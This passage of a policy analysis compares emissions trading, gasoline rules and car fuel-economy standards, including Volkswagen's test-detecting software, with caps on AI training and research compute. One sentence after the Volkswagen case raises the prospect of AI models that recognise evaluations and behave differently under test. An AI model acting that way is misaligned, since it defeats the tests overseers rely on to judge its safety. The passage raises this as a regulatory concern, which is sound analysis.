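| Cost per ton | $444 | $89 |

Now suppose an engineer offers the plant one of three inventions. One makes scrubbers 10% cheaper, one raises their removal rate from 90% to 95%, and one halves the cost of altering the boiler. If an allowance sells for $100, the inventions are worth this much to the plant each year:

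| Invention | Scrubber rule | Permits, plant burns low-sulfur coal | Permits, but another law requires a scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper scrubber | $2 million | 0 | $2 million |
| Scrubber that removes 95% | 0 | 0 | $250,000 |
| Cheaper boiler changes | 0 | $900,000 | 0 |

The situation in the last column is common. In 1995, laws other than the permit program required scrubbers at 86% of the generating units that had them.

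Under the scrubber rule, plants have no reason to pay extra for a scrubber that removes more than the required 90% of sulfur dioxide. A better scrubber might even hurt the industry if regulators responded by tightening the standard, a problem economists call the ratchet effect. Under permits, each extra ton a scrubber removes frees an allowance that the plant can sell. But permits also let most plants avoid scrubbers, which shrinks the market for any scrubber invention.

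### Standards on inputs, technology and emissions

*The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control* (Helfand 1988) models how the form of a standard changes a firm's choices. Economists usually cite this theory from Helfand's 1991 article, *Standards versus Standards*. The firm uses one input that increases pollution and another that reduces it. A regulator can limit output, the polluting input, total emissions, or emissions per unit of output or of an input. It can also require a minimum amount of the input that reduces pollution, as the scrubber rule did.

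To compare the standards fairly, Helfand sets each one so that pollution is the same. A limit on total emissions then leaves the firm with the highest profit, because the firm can choose the most profitable mix of inputs that meets the target. Every other standard pushes it to a different mix that pollutes just as much and earns less.

The firm's output also depends on the type of standard. Output is lowest under a limit on output, followed by a limit on the polluting input, a limit on total emissions, and limits on emissions per unit. It is highest when the regulator requires the pollution-reducing input. Helfand uses this ordering to explain why interest groups care about the form of a rule. Requiring scrubbers protected eastern coal mining, and limits on nitrate fertilizer suit a farm sector that already overproduces.

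A limit on training compute corresponds to a limit on the polluting input. The model implies that such a limit reduces production more than a direct limit on harm would, if a regulator can measure the harm.

The result also depends on the model having a single firm. Helfand's thesis, also titled *Standards versus standards*, finds that when one standard has to cover very different firms, a limit on pollution per unit of output can be more efficient than a limit on emissions. Tradable permits are another way to handle differences between firms, since a plant that can cut a ton for $80 can sell a permit to one that would have to spend $400. The model holds technology fixed, so it cannot show what firms will invent.

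### What inventors did under each rule

In earlier economic models, a permit market prompted more invention than a required technology. Popp tested this prediction by counting US patents on sulfur dioxide control. Inventors received an average of 74.9 a year in 1972–78, 71.0 in 1979–91 and 66.0 in 1992–97. Patenting peaked in the late 1970s, well before trading began, and did not increase after the 1990 law.

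Popp then used government survey data on 180 scrubbers at coal plants to examine what the patents had achieved. Of the 41 scrubbers installed under the 1977 rule, 18 removed exactly 90% of the sulfur dioxide and only 7 removed more. Of the 26 installed in the 1990s without that requirement, 19 removed at least 95%.

To connect these changes with invention, Popp combined past patents into a stock of knowledge for each year $t$:

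$$K_t=\sum_{s=0}^{\infty}e^{-\beta_1 s}\left(1-e^{-\beta_2(s+1)}\right)PAT_{t-s}$$

$PAT_{t-s}$ is the number of patents from $s$ years earlier. The first factor shrinks as a patent becomes obsolete, at rate $\beta_1$, and the second grows as knowledge of it spreads, at rate $\beta_2$. With the main values of 0.1 and 0.25, a patent has its greatest effect after four years. Popp estimated how this stock affected the removal rate of new scrubbers, controlling for the price of low-sulfur coal and the regulations each plant faced. He let the effect differ for patents from 1990 onwards, and used a similar method for running costs.

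| Effect after four years | Patents before the 1990 law | Patents after it |
|---|---|---|
| One patent, on removal rate | +0.0003 percentage points | +0.024 percentage points |
| One year's patents, on removal rate | +0.02 to +0.03 points | +1.58 points |
| One patent, on a scrubber's yearly running cost | −$4,077 | −$6,445 |

Running a scrubber cost $3.05 million a year on average, and a year's worth of the earlier patents, about 71, would have cut that cost by nearly a tenth. Popp estimates that an average patent saved the industry about $6 million over the life of its scrubbers, while firms spent about $1.5 million on research for each patent. The research under the scrubber rule was therefore worthwhile, but it made compliance cheaper without making the air cleaner. Later patents reduced pollution as well as costs.

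The inventions of the late 1970s had almost no effect on sulfur dioxide removal, even when Popp assumed that a patent took 17 years to have its greatest effect, which would put theirs in the 1990s. Popp was testing whether the earlier inventions could have removed more but plants had no reason to install them until 1990. The finding that later patents also saved more money is less secure, because it disappears if patents become obsolete slowly.

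The main result is also uncertain, partly because it rests on 26 scrubbers from the 1990s. The stock of post-1990 patents could only grow during those years, so anything else that steadily improved scrubbers would look like an effect of patents. The 1990 law also gave extra allowances to plants that installed equipment removing at least 90%, so the market price was not the only incentive. Even so, the jump from 90% to 95% is what we would expect once extra removal had a price.

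The permit market changed the direction of scrubber invention without increasing its volume. However, Legal Planet's *Pollution Markets Haven't Stimulated Innovation* (2012) reports a 2012 study by Taylor, a researcher at Berkeley Lab, which found that commercial invention in emissions-reducing technologies peaked before trading programs began and fell to low points a few years into them. Calel's *Adopt or Innovate* cites the same study for the conclusion that past permit markets cut pollution mainly through equipment that was already available.

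Low prices help explain this. Forecasters had expected allowances to sell for $250–350 a ton in the market's first phase, but the price soon fell to about $100. In the example above, that drop reduces the yearly value of the 95% scrubber from about $750,000 to $250,000. According to Berkeley Lab, prices were lower than expected partly because plants found an unexpected variety of ways to cut emissions before trading started and built up a large bank of unused allowances.

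Counting scrubber patents also leaves out inventions elsewhere, just as counting improvements to American cotton would have left out the machines for Indian cotton. Utilities developed cheap ways to alter boilers for Powder River coal. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, estimate that technical improvements, including these, lowered the cost of cutting emissions by almost $50 a ton in the decade before 1995. Most of this happened before trading began, so trading can't explain much of it, though some utilities may have been preparing for the new rules.

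### Emissions and costs

According to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012), power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25%. Emissions reached the 8.95-million-ton target in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million tons by 2010, though by then utilities also expected stricter rules.

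Part of this reduction would have happened anyway. In 1976 and 1980 Congress freed railroads to set their own freight rates, and by 1993 the average rate for hauling Powder River coal to the Midwest had fallen by more than half. Emissions from the plants the permit program later covered were already falling between 1985 and 1993. Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate that railroad deregulation accounts for about a third of the reductions in the program's early years.

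Low-sulfur coal did most of the work in the first phase. About 52% of the 263 units relied mainly on switching or blending coal, and they produced 59% of the reductions. Only about 10% installed scrubbers, but these supplied 28% of the reductions. (Popp cites a higher estimate for scrubbers, 45% of the reductions in 1995.)

How much money the permit market saved depends on what it is compared with. Carlson and colleagues projected that, once fully running, it could save almost $1.6 billion a year compared with forcing plants to install scrubbers, and $784 million a year compared with a uniform limit on each plant's emission rate. Much of the projected gain over scrubbers therefore came from letting plants choose their method, including which coal to burn, which a uniform limit would also have allowed.

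Trading saved less than projected. Plants spent $280 million more in 1995 and $339 million more in 1996 than the cheapest way of achieving the same cuts would have cost, and slightly more than they would have spent under a uniform limit. Chan and colleagues estimated from plants' choices in 2002 that trading saved about $200 million compared with a uniform limit, a quarter of what Carlson and colleagues had projected.

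One reason is that cheap coal reduced the cost of complying with every flexible rule. Carlson and colleagues estimate that changes in fuel prices lowered the cost of cutting emissions by about $200 a ton between 1985 and 1995. Once nearly every plant could cut a ton cheaply, plants had less to gain by trading.

Many utilities also bought scrubbers they did not need. Some state regulators agreed in advance that customers would pay for scrubbers, but left it unclear whether utilities could recover the cost of other methods. Congress also set aside 3.5 million bonus allowances for plants that installed scrubbers, again to protect mining jobs. The number of scrubbers at older plants rose by 50% between 1995 and 2002, although Carlson and colleagues had assumed that no more would be worth building. Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* adds that the two railroads carrying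 most low-sulfur coal kept some of the savings by charging more to the plants that needed the coal most.

The 2002 estimate probably understates the long-run benefit. The plants that Chan and colleagues studied emitted 40% more than their annual allocation that year and covered the difference with saved and purchased allowances, so they had not yet made the hardest cuts. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of saving allowances for later.

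### Metering the smokestack

A cap on emissions worked here because regulators could measure emissions directly. Each plant had to monitor its smokestacks continuously, and the law fined owners $2,000 for every ton not covered by an allowance, many times the usual price of an allowance. Compliance was nearly 100%. The plants were also large, fixed in place and few enough to inspect.

According to the USDA Economic Research Service, regulators can easily measure emissions from a pipe or smokestack, but farm runoff is difficult or even impossible to observe, which is a reason to regulate farmers' inputs and methods instead. AI regulators have no equivalent of a smokestack meter for the harm a model may cause.

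Even with accurate meters, a rule's effect depends on what it measures. In the 1970s, regulators judged sulfur dioxide largely by its concentration in the air near a plant. Utilities responded by building more than 400 tall smokestacks, which improved local air but sent the pollution far downwind, where it fell as acid rain. Under the 1990 law, regulators counted the tons leaving the stack, so taller stacks no longer helped utilities comply.

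The harm from a ton of sulfur dioxide, however, depends on where it is emitted. Chan and colleagues estimate that trading moved emissions from thinly populated western areas to the Midwest and East, making health damage in 2002 about $2.1 billion, or 1.8%, higher than if each plant had emitted according to its own allocation. The program's total benefits were far larger. Schmalensee and Stavins report estimates of $59–116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5–2 billion. More than 95% of the benefits came from less fine-particle pollution, although Congress had acted because of acid rain. Counting tons of sulfur dioxide turned out to be a good way to measure this more serious harm.

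Congress had fixed the cap in law, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not tighten it as evidence of the health damage grew. In 2005 the agency tried to do so anyway by requiring plants in many eastern states to give up extra allowances for each ton they emitted. The price of an allowance rose above $1,200 that year. States and utilities sued, and in 2008 a federal court struck down the rule, partly because unlimited trading ignored how much each state's pollution affected its neighbors. The price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The EPA's next rule set separate limits for each state, which removed most of the demand for national allowances. They sold for $0.56 a ton at the 2012 auction, so plants again had almost no financial reward for removing more sulfur dioxide than required.

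## Gasoline recipes and car standards: rules aimed at a stand-in for the harm

US gasoline rules from the same period show that, despite the sulfur dioxide record, setting a limit and letting firms decide how to meet it does not always work. To reduce smog, the federal government limited the total quantity of certain compounds that gasoline could give off, and refiners chose which ones to remove. California also limited specific compounds. The federal approach cost drivers much less but barely improved air quality.

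Federal regulators had picked a measurable quantity that was a poor proxy for the harm they wanted to reduce. Fuel economy standards for cars also rely on proxies, and car makers in several countries have found ways to comply without saving much fuel.

### The compounds refiners removed

Ground-level ozone contributes to asthma, bronchitis and early deaths. It forms in the air from nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds (VOCs) rather than being emitted by cars. Gasoline gives off many different VOCs, some almost 80 times as reactive as others, so the same weight of vapor can produce very different amounts of ozone.

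The EPA began limiting how readily gasoline evaporates in 1989 and extended its strictest limits to every state in 1992. From 1995 the smoggiest areas had to use reformulated gasoline, which cut VOC emissions by at least 15%. These rules all treated a gram of one VOC the same as a gram of another. California introduced its own gasoline in 1996, with a tighter limit on total VOCs and separate limits on the most reactive ones.

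The rules took effect at different times in different places, so Auffhammer and Kellogg (2011) could use difference-in-differences in *Clearing the Air?*, with areas that had no new rule as the comparison group. They also looked for a sudden drop in ozone when a rule took effect. This test works for gasoline because every car on the road burns the new fuel at once, whereas a rule on new cars takes years to affect most traffic.

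The evaporation limits had no measurable effect on ozone. Federal reformulated gasoline lowered it by 2.2–2.8% and California's gasoline by 6.3–8.6%, depending on whether the estimates allowed for existing trends. In the Los Angeles–San Diego area, which had California's worst air, the reduction was 16%.

*Improving Air Quality by Reformulating Gasoline*, in *Resources*, explains that refiners met the federal limits mainly by removing butane, which is cheap to take out but forms little ozone. Olefins and aromatic hydrocarbons form much more ozone but cost more to remove, so refiners left them in unless a rule required otherwise.

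Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a ton of butane costs $1,000 and prevents one ton of ozone, while removing a ton of olefins costs $5,000 and prevents ten. Removing butane is the cheaper way to comply with a rule that counts tons removed, even though removing olefins prevents ozone at half the cost per ton.

| Rule | What the refiner removes | Cost | Ozone prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
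| Cut VOCs by 10 tons, of any kind | 10 tons of butane | $10,000 | 10 tons |
| Cut olefins by 10 tons | 10 tons of olefins | $50,000 | 100 tons |
| Prevent 10 tons of ozone, by any method | 1 ton of olefins | $5,000 | 10 tons |

Auffhammer and Kellogg conclude that regulators may have to give up some flexibility to get cleaner air. The last row suggests a narrower conclusion, that the federal rule's weakness was what it measured. A refiner choosing freely under a limit that counted ozone would prevent as much ozone as under the first rule, at half the cost. A limit that weighted each compound by its reactivity could have kept the flexibility.

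The federal evaporation limits added 1 to 1.5 cents to the price of a gallon, or roughly $500–800 million a year outside California. California's rule added 8 to 11 cents. The economists roughly estimate that the deaths it prevented were alone worth more than this added cost, but its ozone benefits seem to have been limited outside Southern California.

California's result is harder to estimate than the federal one because the whole state switched in the same year, so any other change in its air at that time could distort the estimate. A later working paper, *Localizing Environmental Regulation* (Aldy and Auffhammer, 2023), used new data running to 2020 and again found large improvements from California's gasoline and small or statistically insignificant ones from the federal rules. California also tightened its limits on tailpipe emissions during those years, so the gasoline may not account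 for all of the improvement.

### Japanese cars that gained weight

A flat fuel economy standard is harder to meet for a large car than for a small one. The world's four largest car markets, China, Europe, Japan and the United States, have therefore set easier targets for heavier or larger cars. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, write such a rule as

$$e\geq\sigma(a)+\kappa$$

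where $e$ is the car's fuel economy, $a$ is its weight or size, $\kappa$ is a constant, and $\sigma(a)$ falls as $a$ rises. A car maker can comply by raising $e$, as the regulator hopes, or by raising $a$.

Japan's fuel economy targets fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the standard in force until 2010, the target was 13 km per liter for a car weighing just under 1,520 kg, but only 10.5 for a car of 1,520 kg. A 1,480 kg car that traveled 12 km on a liter missed its target by 1 km. If its maker added 40 kg, the car might manage only 11.9 km, but it would beat its new target by 1.4. Makers had to meet the targets on average across all their sales, so this surplus could also make up for another model's shortfall.

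Ito and Sallee sorted all the car models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013 into 10 kg weight groups. The groups at the thresholds held more than twice as many models as their neighbors. They fitted a smooth curve to the rest of the distribution to estimate how many models would have been there without the rule. The group at 1,520 kg held 3.75 times the estimated number. When the government introduced a new standard with different thresholds in 2009, the clusters moved to the new thresholds. A change in buyers' tastes is very unlikely to explain that move.

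About 10% of models became heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kg on average, or roughly a tenth of their weight. This is probably an underestimate, because the researchers assumed that no car moved up by more than one step.

Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. An extra 110 kg raises the chance that a car is involved in a death during its lifetime by about 0.02 percentage points. If a life is valued at $9.3 million, the added risk costs about $2,000 per car. Japan sells around 5 million new cars a year, so if a tenth of them are that much heavier than they would have been, the yearly cost is about $1 billion. The standard measured only fuel economy and weight, so it did not penalize car makers for the added danger.

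In Ito and Sallee's simulations, setting easier targets for heavy cars was cheaper than a flat standard that each car had to meet separately. But the weight-based standard cost twice as much as a flat standard with tradable credits, according to High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*. Distortions to car weight accounted for 30% of the policy's total cost. Credits would have eased the burden on makers of heavy cars, as allowances did for utilities with expensive scrubbers, without rewarding anyone for making a car heavier.

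Efficiency may not be the only motive for such rules. Since the 2011 model year, US targets have depended on a car's footprint, the area of the rectangle between its four tires. Some critics argue that the government chose this system to favor Detroit's manufacturers, which have an advantage in large vehicles. This would fit Helfand's explanation of why interest groups care about the form of a standard.

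### Better engines in bigger cars

Before the footprint system, US regulators set one target for passenger cars of all sizes. It rose from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985, fell briefly, and was back at 27.5 by 1990, where it stayed. Engineers kept improving cars throughout, but most of the improvement went into making them larger and more powerful.

Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on steroids*, measured this by separating technical progress from the choice of what kind of car to build. The model is

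$$mpg_{it}=a(t)\,f(w_{it},hp_{it},tq_{it})$$

where $mpg_{it}$ is the fuel economy of model $i$ in year $t$, and $w$, $hp$ and $tq$ are its weight, horsepower and torque (the engine's turning force). The function $f$ describes what a maker gives up in fuel economy for a heavier or more powerful car. The term $a(t)$ rises when engineers get more miles from a gallon in a car of the same weight and power, for instance by replacing carburetors with fuel injection.

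Between 1980 and 2006, the average fuel economy of new US vehicles rose by about 15%. It could have risen by nearly 60% if weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels. MIT News' *The case of the missing gas mileage* reports that average weight instead rose by 26% and horsepower by 107%. In an earlier version of the study, Knittel estimated that a 10% cut in a passenger car's weight is associated with about 4.3% better fuel economy, and a 10% cut in horsepower with about 2.6%. Applied to the whole fleet, these estimates imply that the added weight reduced potential fuel economy by about 9% and the added power by about 17%. Without either increase, the recent average of 27 miles per gallon would have been about 36, close to Knittel's published figure of 37.

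Anyone who judged car technology by official fuel economy would therefore have missed most of the progress. A standard that demanded more each year might have captured more of it. Knittel found that passenger-car technology improved by 3.07% a year while the standard was tightening, compared with an average of 1.76% over the whole period. Gasoline was also expensive in the early 1980s, so the faster improvement was not all due to the standard.

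The US rules also left a large gap by counting sport utility vehicles (SUVs) as light trucks, for which the target was only about 20 miles per gallon in 1990. Light trucks grew from about 20% of passenger vehicle sales in 1980 to 51% in 2004, so the average target across all new vehicles barely changed after 1983, although the target for cars had risen. Buyers had other reasons to choose SUVs, including a 30% fall in the real price of gasoline between 1980 and 2004, and Knittel's estimates do not show how much of the shift the rules caused.

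### Laboratory tests and road driving

Japanese and US car makers changed real features of their cars, even if not the ones regulators had in mind. In Europe, many of the fuel economy gains appeared only in laboratory tests.

The European Union (EU) announced its first binding limit on cars' carbon emissions in 2007 and began enforcing it in 2012. No manufacturer met the standard when the EU announced it. If they had not changed their cars, manufacturers would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car sold. Several national governments also began to tax cars according to their emission ratings.

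Each rating came from a laboratory test in which a driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds on a treadmill. Car makers paid the testing firms, and the rules left many details unspecified. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes manufacturers taping over the seams of test cars, removing side mirrors and roof racks, and overinflating the tires. Manufacturers could also tune engines to perform well at the specific speeds in the test.

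The economists measured cars' fuel use on the road with records from a Dutch company that provides fuel cards to drivers. The records covered 66 million visits to fuel stations between 2004 and 2015, and drivers entered their odometer reading each time they filled up. For models made before 2007, the gap between road and laboratory fuel use was small and fairly stable. It then grew, averaging more than 50% for 2014 models. At that gap, a car rated at 5 liters per 100 km would use more than 7.5 on the road.

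Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have made less effort to save it than other people. That could widen the gap in any one year, but it does not easily explain why the gap grew just as the new rules arrived, or why it grew for all manufacturers.

Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the fuel savings shown in laboratory ratings since the policy began were false. They value the carbon emissions that the ratings missed across Europe in 2010–14 at $1.2 billion a year, or about 30 million tons a year at $40 a ton.

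The cheating also benefited car buyers. Cars were cheaper to make than if manufacturers had complied honestly, and Reynaert and Sallee calculate that buyers gained more from lower prices than they lost by choosing cars on false information. Buyers therefore had less reason than one might expect to press for a better test, and the harm fell on everyone affected by the emissions.

Volkswagen broke a different rule, the limit on nitrogen oxides, one of the two groups of pollutants that form ozone. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing illegal software in about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States. The software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. It ran the emission controls fully during tests and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen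 soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. Regulators of AI may face a similar problem with models that can recognize an evaluation.

### A price on fuel

A fuel economy standard limits fuel per mile, but oil use and carbon emissions depend on the total fuel burned. Drivers whose cars need less fuel may drive more, which economists call the rebound effect. A fuel tax applies to every gallon, however the driver comes to use it. The three policies reward different behavior:

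| Response | Effect on fuel burned | Flat standard | Weight-based standard | Fuel tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient engine | Lower | Rewards | Rewards | Rewards |
| Extra weight to cross a threshold | Higher | Penalizes | Rewards | Penalizes |
| Less driving | Lower | No effect | No effect | Rewards |
| Taped seams in the test | None | Rewards | Rewards | No effect |

A fuel tax is an input control on driving. It works well against carbon emissions because they are proportional to the amount of fuel a car burns. It would work less well against smog, because two gallons with different recipes can form very different amounts of ozone, and so can the same gallon used in different places. How closely the measured quantity tracks the particular harm therefore matters more than whether the rule applies to an input or an outcome.

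Fuel prices also affect what car makers invent. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues divided the car industry's patents in 80 countries into clean ones, such as those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and dirty ones for internal combustion engines. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, filed more clean patents and fewer dirty ones.

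ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation?*, a think tank's summary of a review by Popp, cites an estimate that a 10% rise in fuel prices increases clean invention by 10% and reduces dirty invention by 6%. At those rates, a firm that would have filed 20 clean patents and 80 dirty ones would instead file 22 and about 75. Its total would fall only slightly, so the higher price mainly redirects invention, as the theory of directed technical change predicts. The shift is also small, so a modest tax would leave this firm working mostly on combustion engines.

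Firms' past inventions add to the difficulty. Aghion and colleagues found that firms tended to keep inventing in the kind of technology that they, and others around them, had patented before. A car maker with decades of engine patents has engineers and knowledge that make the next engine patent easier to produce. Once a tax had led firms to build up clean patents, the same tendency would make them more likely to continue with clean technology. Fuel economy standards may influence invention in a similar way, but a maker that can comply by adding weight or taping seams has less need to invent.

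### Gaps in coverage and faults in measurement

Rules of this kind can fail because they cover too little or because they measure the wrong thing. US car standards covered too little, since a stricter target for passenger cars could do little about the growing number of buyers who chose light trucks. Regulators could have reduced the problem by holding trucks to the same target. The federal gasoline limits had no comparable gap, and refiners complied with them, but ozone stayed much the same because the limits counted grams of vapor regardless of how readily that vapor forms ozone.

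Looking at where the restricted activity went can help a regulator tell these failures apart. If a rule covers too little, activity moves outside it, as in the shift to light trucks. This is called leakage. If the rule relies on a poor measure, the activity stays inside the rule and the official figures look good while the harm continues. A policy can have both problems.

Tightening a rule that relies on a poor measure may or may not help. A refiner that has already removed all the butane must start removing compounds that are more reactive to meet a lower limit, which may be why reformulated gasoline reduced ozone a little when the earlier limits had not. In Europe, though, the gap between cars' test results and their performance on the road widened as the standard came into force. The stricter standard gave manufacturers more reason to manipulate the test.

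Researchers found these faults using data from outside the compliance tests, such as air-monitor readings, fuel-card records and on-road measurements. Without such data, regulators would have had little reason to doubt that the rules were working.

A cap on training compute could fail in two ways. Developers might shift work to uses of compute that the cap leaves out, such as generating training data with existing models, and regulators could respond by counting those uses too. Or a developer might stay under the cap and still produce a model as dangerous as the ones regulators wanted to prevent, because better algorithms had reduced the compute it needed. Combined controls on chips, data and access to other models could close the first kind of gap, but they would not make compute a better measure of danger.

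## Caps on research compute: what past AI innovations needed

Better algorithms weaken a cap on training compute, but finding them also takes compute. If past innovations needed a lot of compute, a cap that covered research would slow the discovery of better algorithms. If those innovations needed little, governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict the research itself.

### Thirty-six innovations

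Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that tries to prevent human extinction from AI. His paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 pretraining innovations that went into two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or into their predecessors. Both models were among the best open models when released, and their developers described the training in unusual detail. The list includes only methods that the developers used or cited as inspiration.

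For each innovation, Barnett worked from the paper that introduced it and added up the operations the researchers used to train all their models, including the trial runs that test what each part of a method contributes. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of their chips, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). One H100 runs at 989 TFLOP/s.

| Innovation | What it does | Total operations (FLOP) | Chip speed (TFLOP/s) |
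|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Now-dominant network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW (2018) | Adjusts the model during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps values inside the network stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the transformer's main step | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

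A single H100 at full speed could repeat every experiment in the transformer paper in about 11 hours. Barnett measured both the total operations each innovation needed and the computing power of the hardware used, and ZeRO shows why both were necessary. It computes the same result as older methods, so nobody had to train a whole model to check it, but testing it took the equivalent of about 50 H100s working together. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations because, like ZeRO, they compute the same result as older methods.

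A regulator could cap the number of operations or the amount of hardware. Barnett found that capping operations at the compute used to train GPT-2, around 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half the innovations. Capping hardware at eight H100s, which can perform 10²¹ operations in a day and a half, would also have ruled out about half. The two caps block different innovations. ZeRO stays under the operations cap but exceeds the hardware cap, so a rule with both would block more than a cap on operations alone.

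Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that chip export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. Counting every innovation above the cap as lost may even overstate the cap's effect, because researchers might have managed with smaller experiments or run their chips for longer.

However, half the innovations does not mean half the progress, because the catalog gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. The transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and would have fit easily under either cap. Under a strict cap, though, its inventors might not have recognized its full value, since its advantage over older designs grows with scale.

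### Why the compute behind an innovation doubles each year

Among innovations that needed more than a negligible number of operations, the number needed grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Most of this growth came from using faster or more numerous chips, whose combined speed grew 2.14-fold a year, and the rest came from using them for longer. The compute that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on compute per innovation nearly doubled each year.

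Researchers may have used this much compute because they needed it or because it was available. As models grow, researchers have to test new methods on larger ones, so each test takes more compute. But laboratories were also buying chips for other reasons, and researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments. Barnett's data show that operations and chip speed rose together, which fits both explanations.

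If researchers needed the compute they used, a fixed cap becomes stricter every year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times the GPT-2 cap, and about a thousand H100s. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could then slow algorithmic progress, though it would still be 10 to 100 times below the training compute of frontier models in 2025. If researchers used the compute only because they had it, they could return to smaller experiments with little loss.

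### What the catalog leaves out

Papers seldom report failed experiments. If researchers spent ten times as much compute on failures as on published work (an invented figure), byte-pair encoding, the transformer and AdamW would still fit within a single budget of 10²¹ FLOP, but RMSNorm and FlashAttention would not. However, Barnett suggests that a regulator might renew the budget every month. FlashAttention would then take about seven months, so this kind of cap would delay expensive innovations more than prevent them.

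The catalog also leaves out most of the work of confirming that a method holds up at scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry researchers who say that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in large ones. The catalog doesn't count the earlier research that each innovation built on, either. These omissions all make it look as if innovations needed less compute than they did.

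The catalog is also biased toward published methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep many of their methods secret, and those may have needed more compute. Some papers do not say what hardware they used. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek itself invented 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett attributes to DeepSeek-V3. The catalog excludes post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behavior and reasoning. Post-training experiments have usually been cheaper, but developers now spend much more on them.

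The largest uncertainty is how researchers would behave under a cap. Everything in the catalog comes from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. Barnett expects that scarcity would lead researchers to run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small models.

### Spending at four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu approached the question through spending, asking whether laboratories had substituted compute for researchers as compute became cheaper. If a laboratory minimizes its costs, the production function for AI research implies

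$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

where $w$ is researchers' pay, $r$ is the price of compute, and $K$, $L$ and $\sigma$ again stand for research compute, researchers and the elasticity of substitution.

The data are 27 yearly observations, covering OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, pay from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes the two strong substitutes.

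They then instead measured research compute as the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its largest model. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

The same history can give very different estimates of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, depending on whether research compute is measured as a total or by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. Suppose that pay doubles and the price of compute halves, so that researchers become four times as expensive relative to compute. A laboratory keeps its staff and buys 36 times as much research compute. Measured by total compute, the elasticity is about 2.58. But suppose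 the laboratory's largest model also takes 36 times as much compute to train. The laboratory can then run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, although each costs 18 times as much, or nine times as much relative to pay. Measured by these experiments, the elasticity is zero, because the laboratory has not replaced any of them with researchers.

Neither estimate is secure. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the result, but it did. The second estimate has a worse problem because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. Based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they acknowledge that it could make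 the second estimate badly wrong. It also conflicts with the estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs that year.

A cap would have very different effects under the two versions. Suppose a laboratory keeps its researchers, both inputs have equal weight, and research output starts at 1.

| What falls to a tenth | Raw compute matters, elasticity 2.58 | Near-frontier experiments matter, elasticity 0 |
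|---|---|---|
| Research compute only | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Research compute and the largest training runs | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The last figure follows from how Whitfill and Wu define an experiment. If everyone's largest models become ten times smaller, so do the experiments researchers need, and a tenth of the compute is enough to run as many as before. A worldwide cap might leave algorithm research at full speed, though on methods for smaller models. A single laboratory that was capped while trying to match unrestricted rivals would lose 90% of its research output.

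In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive because the data are weak and nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with training runs. They suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and labor. They also suggest a cheaper option, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Even rough answers would help, because if researchers and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers alone would raise output by 47% at an elasticity of 2.58 and not at all at an elasticity of zero.

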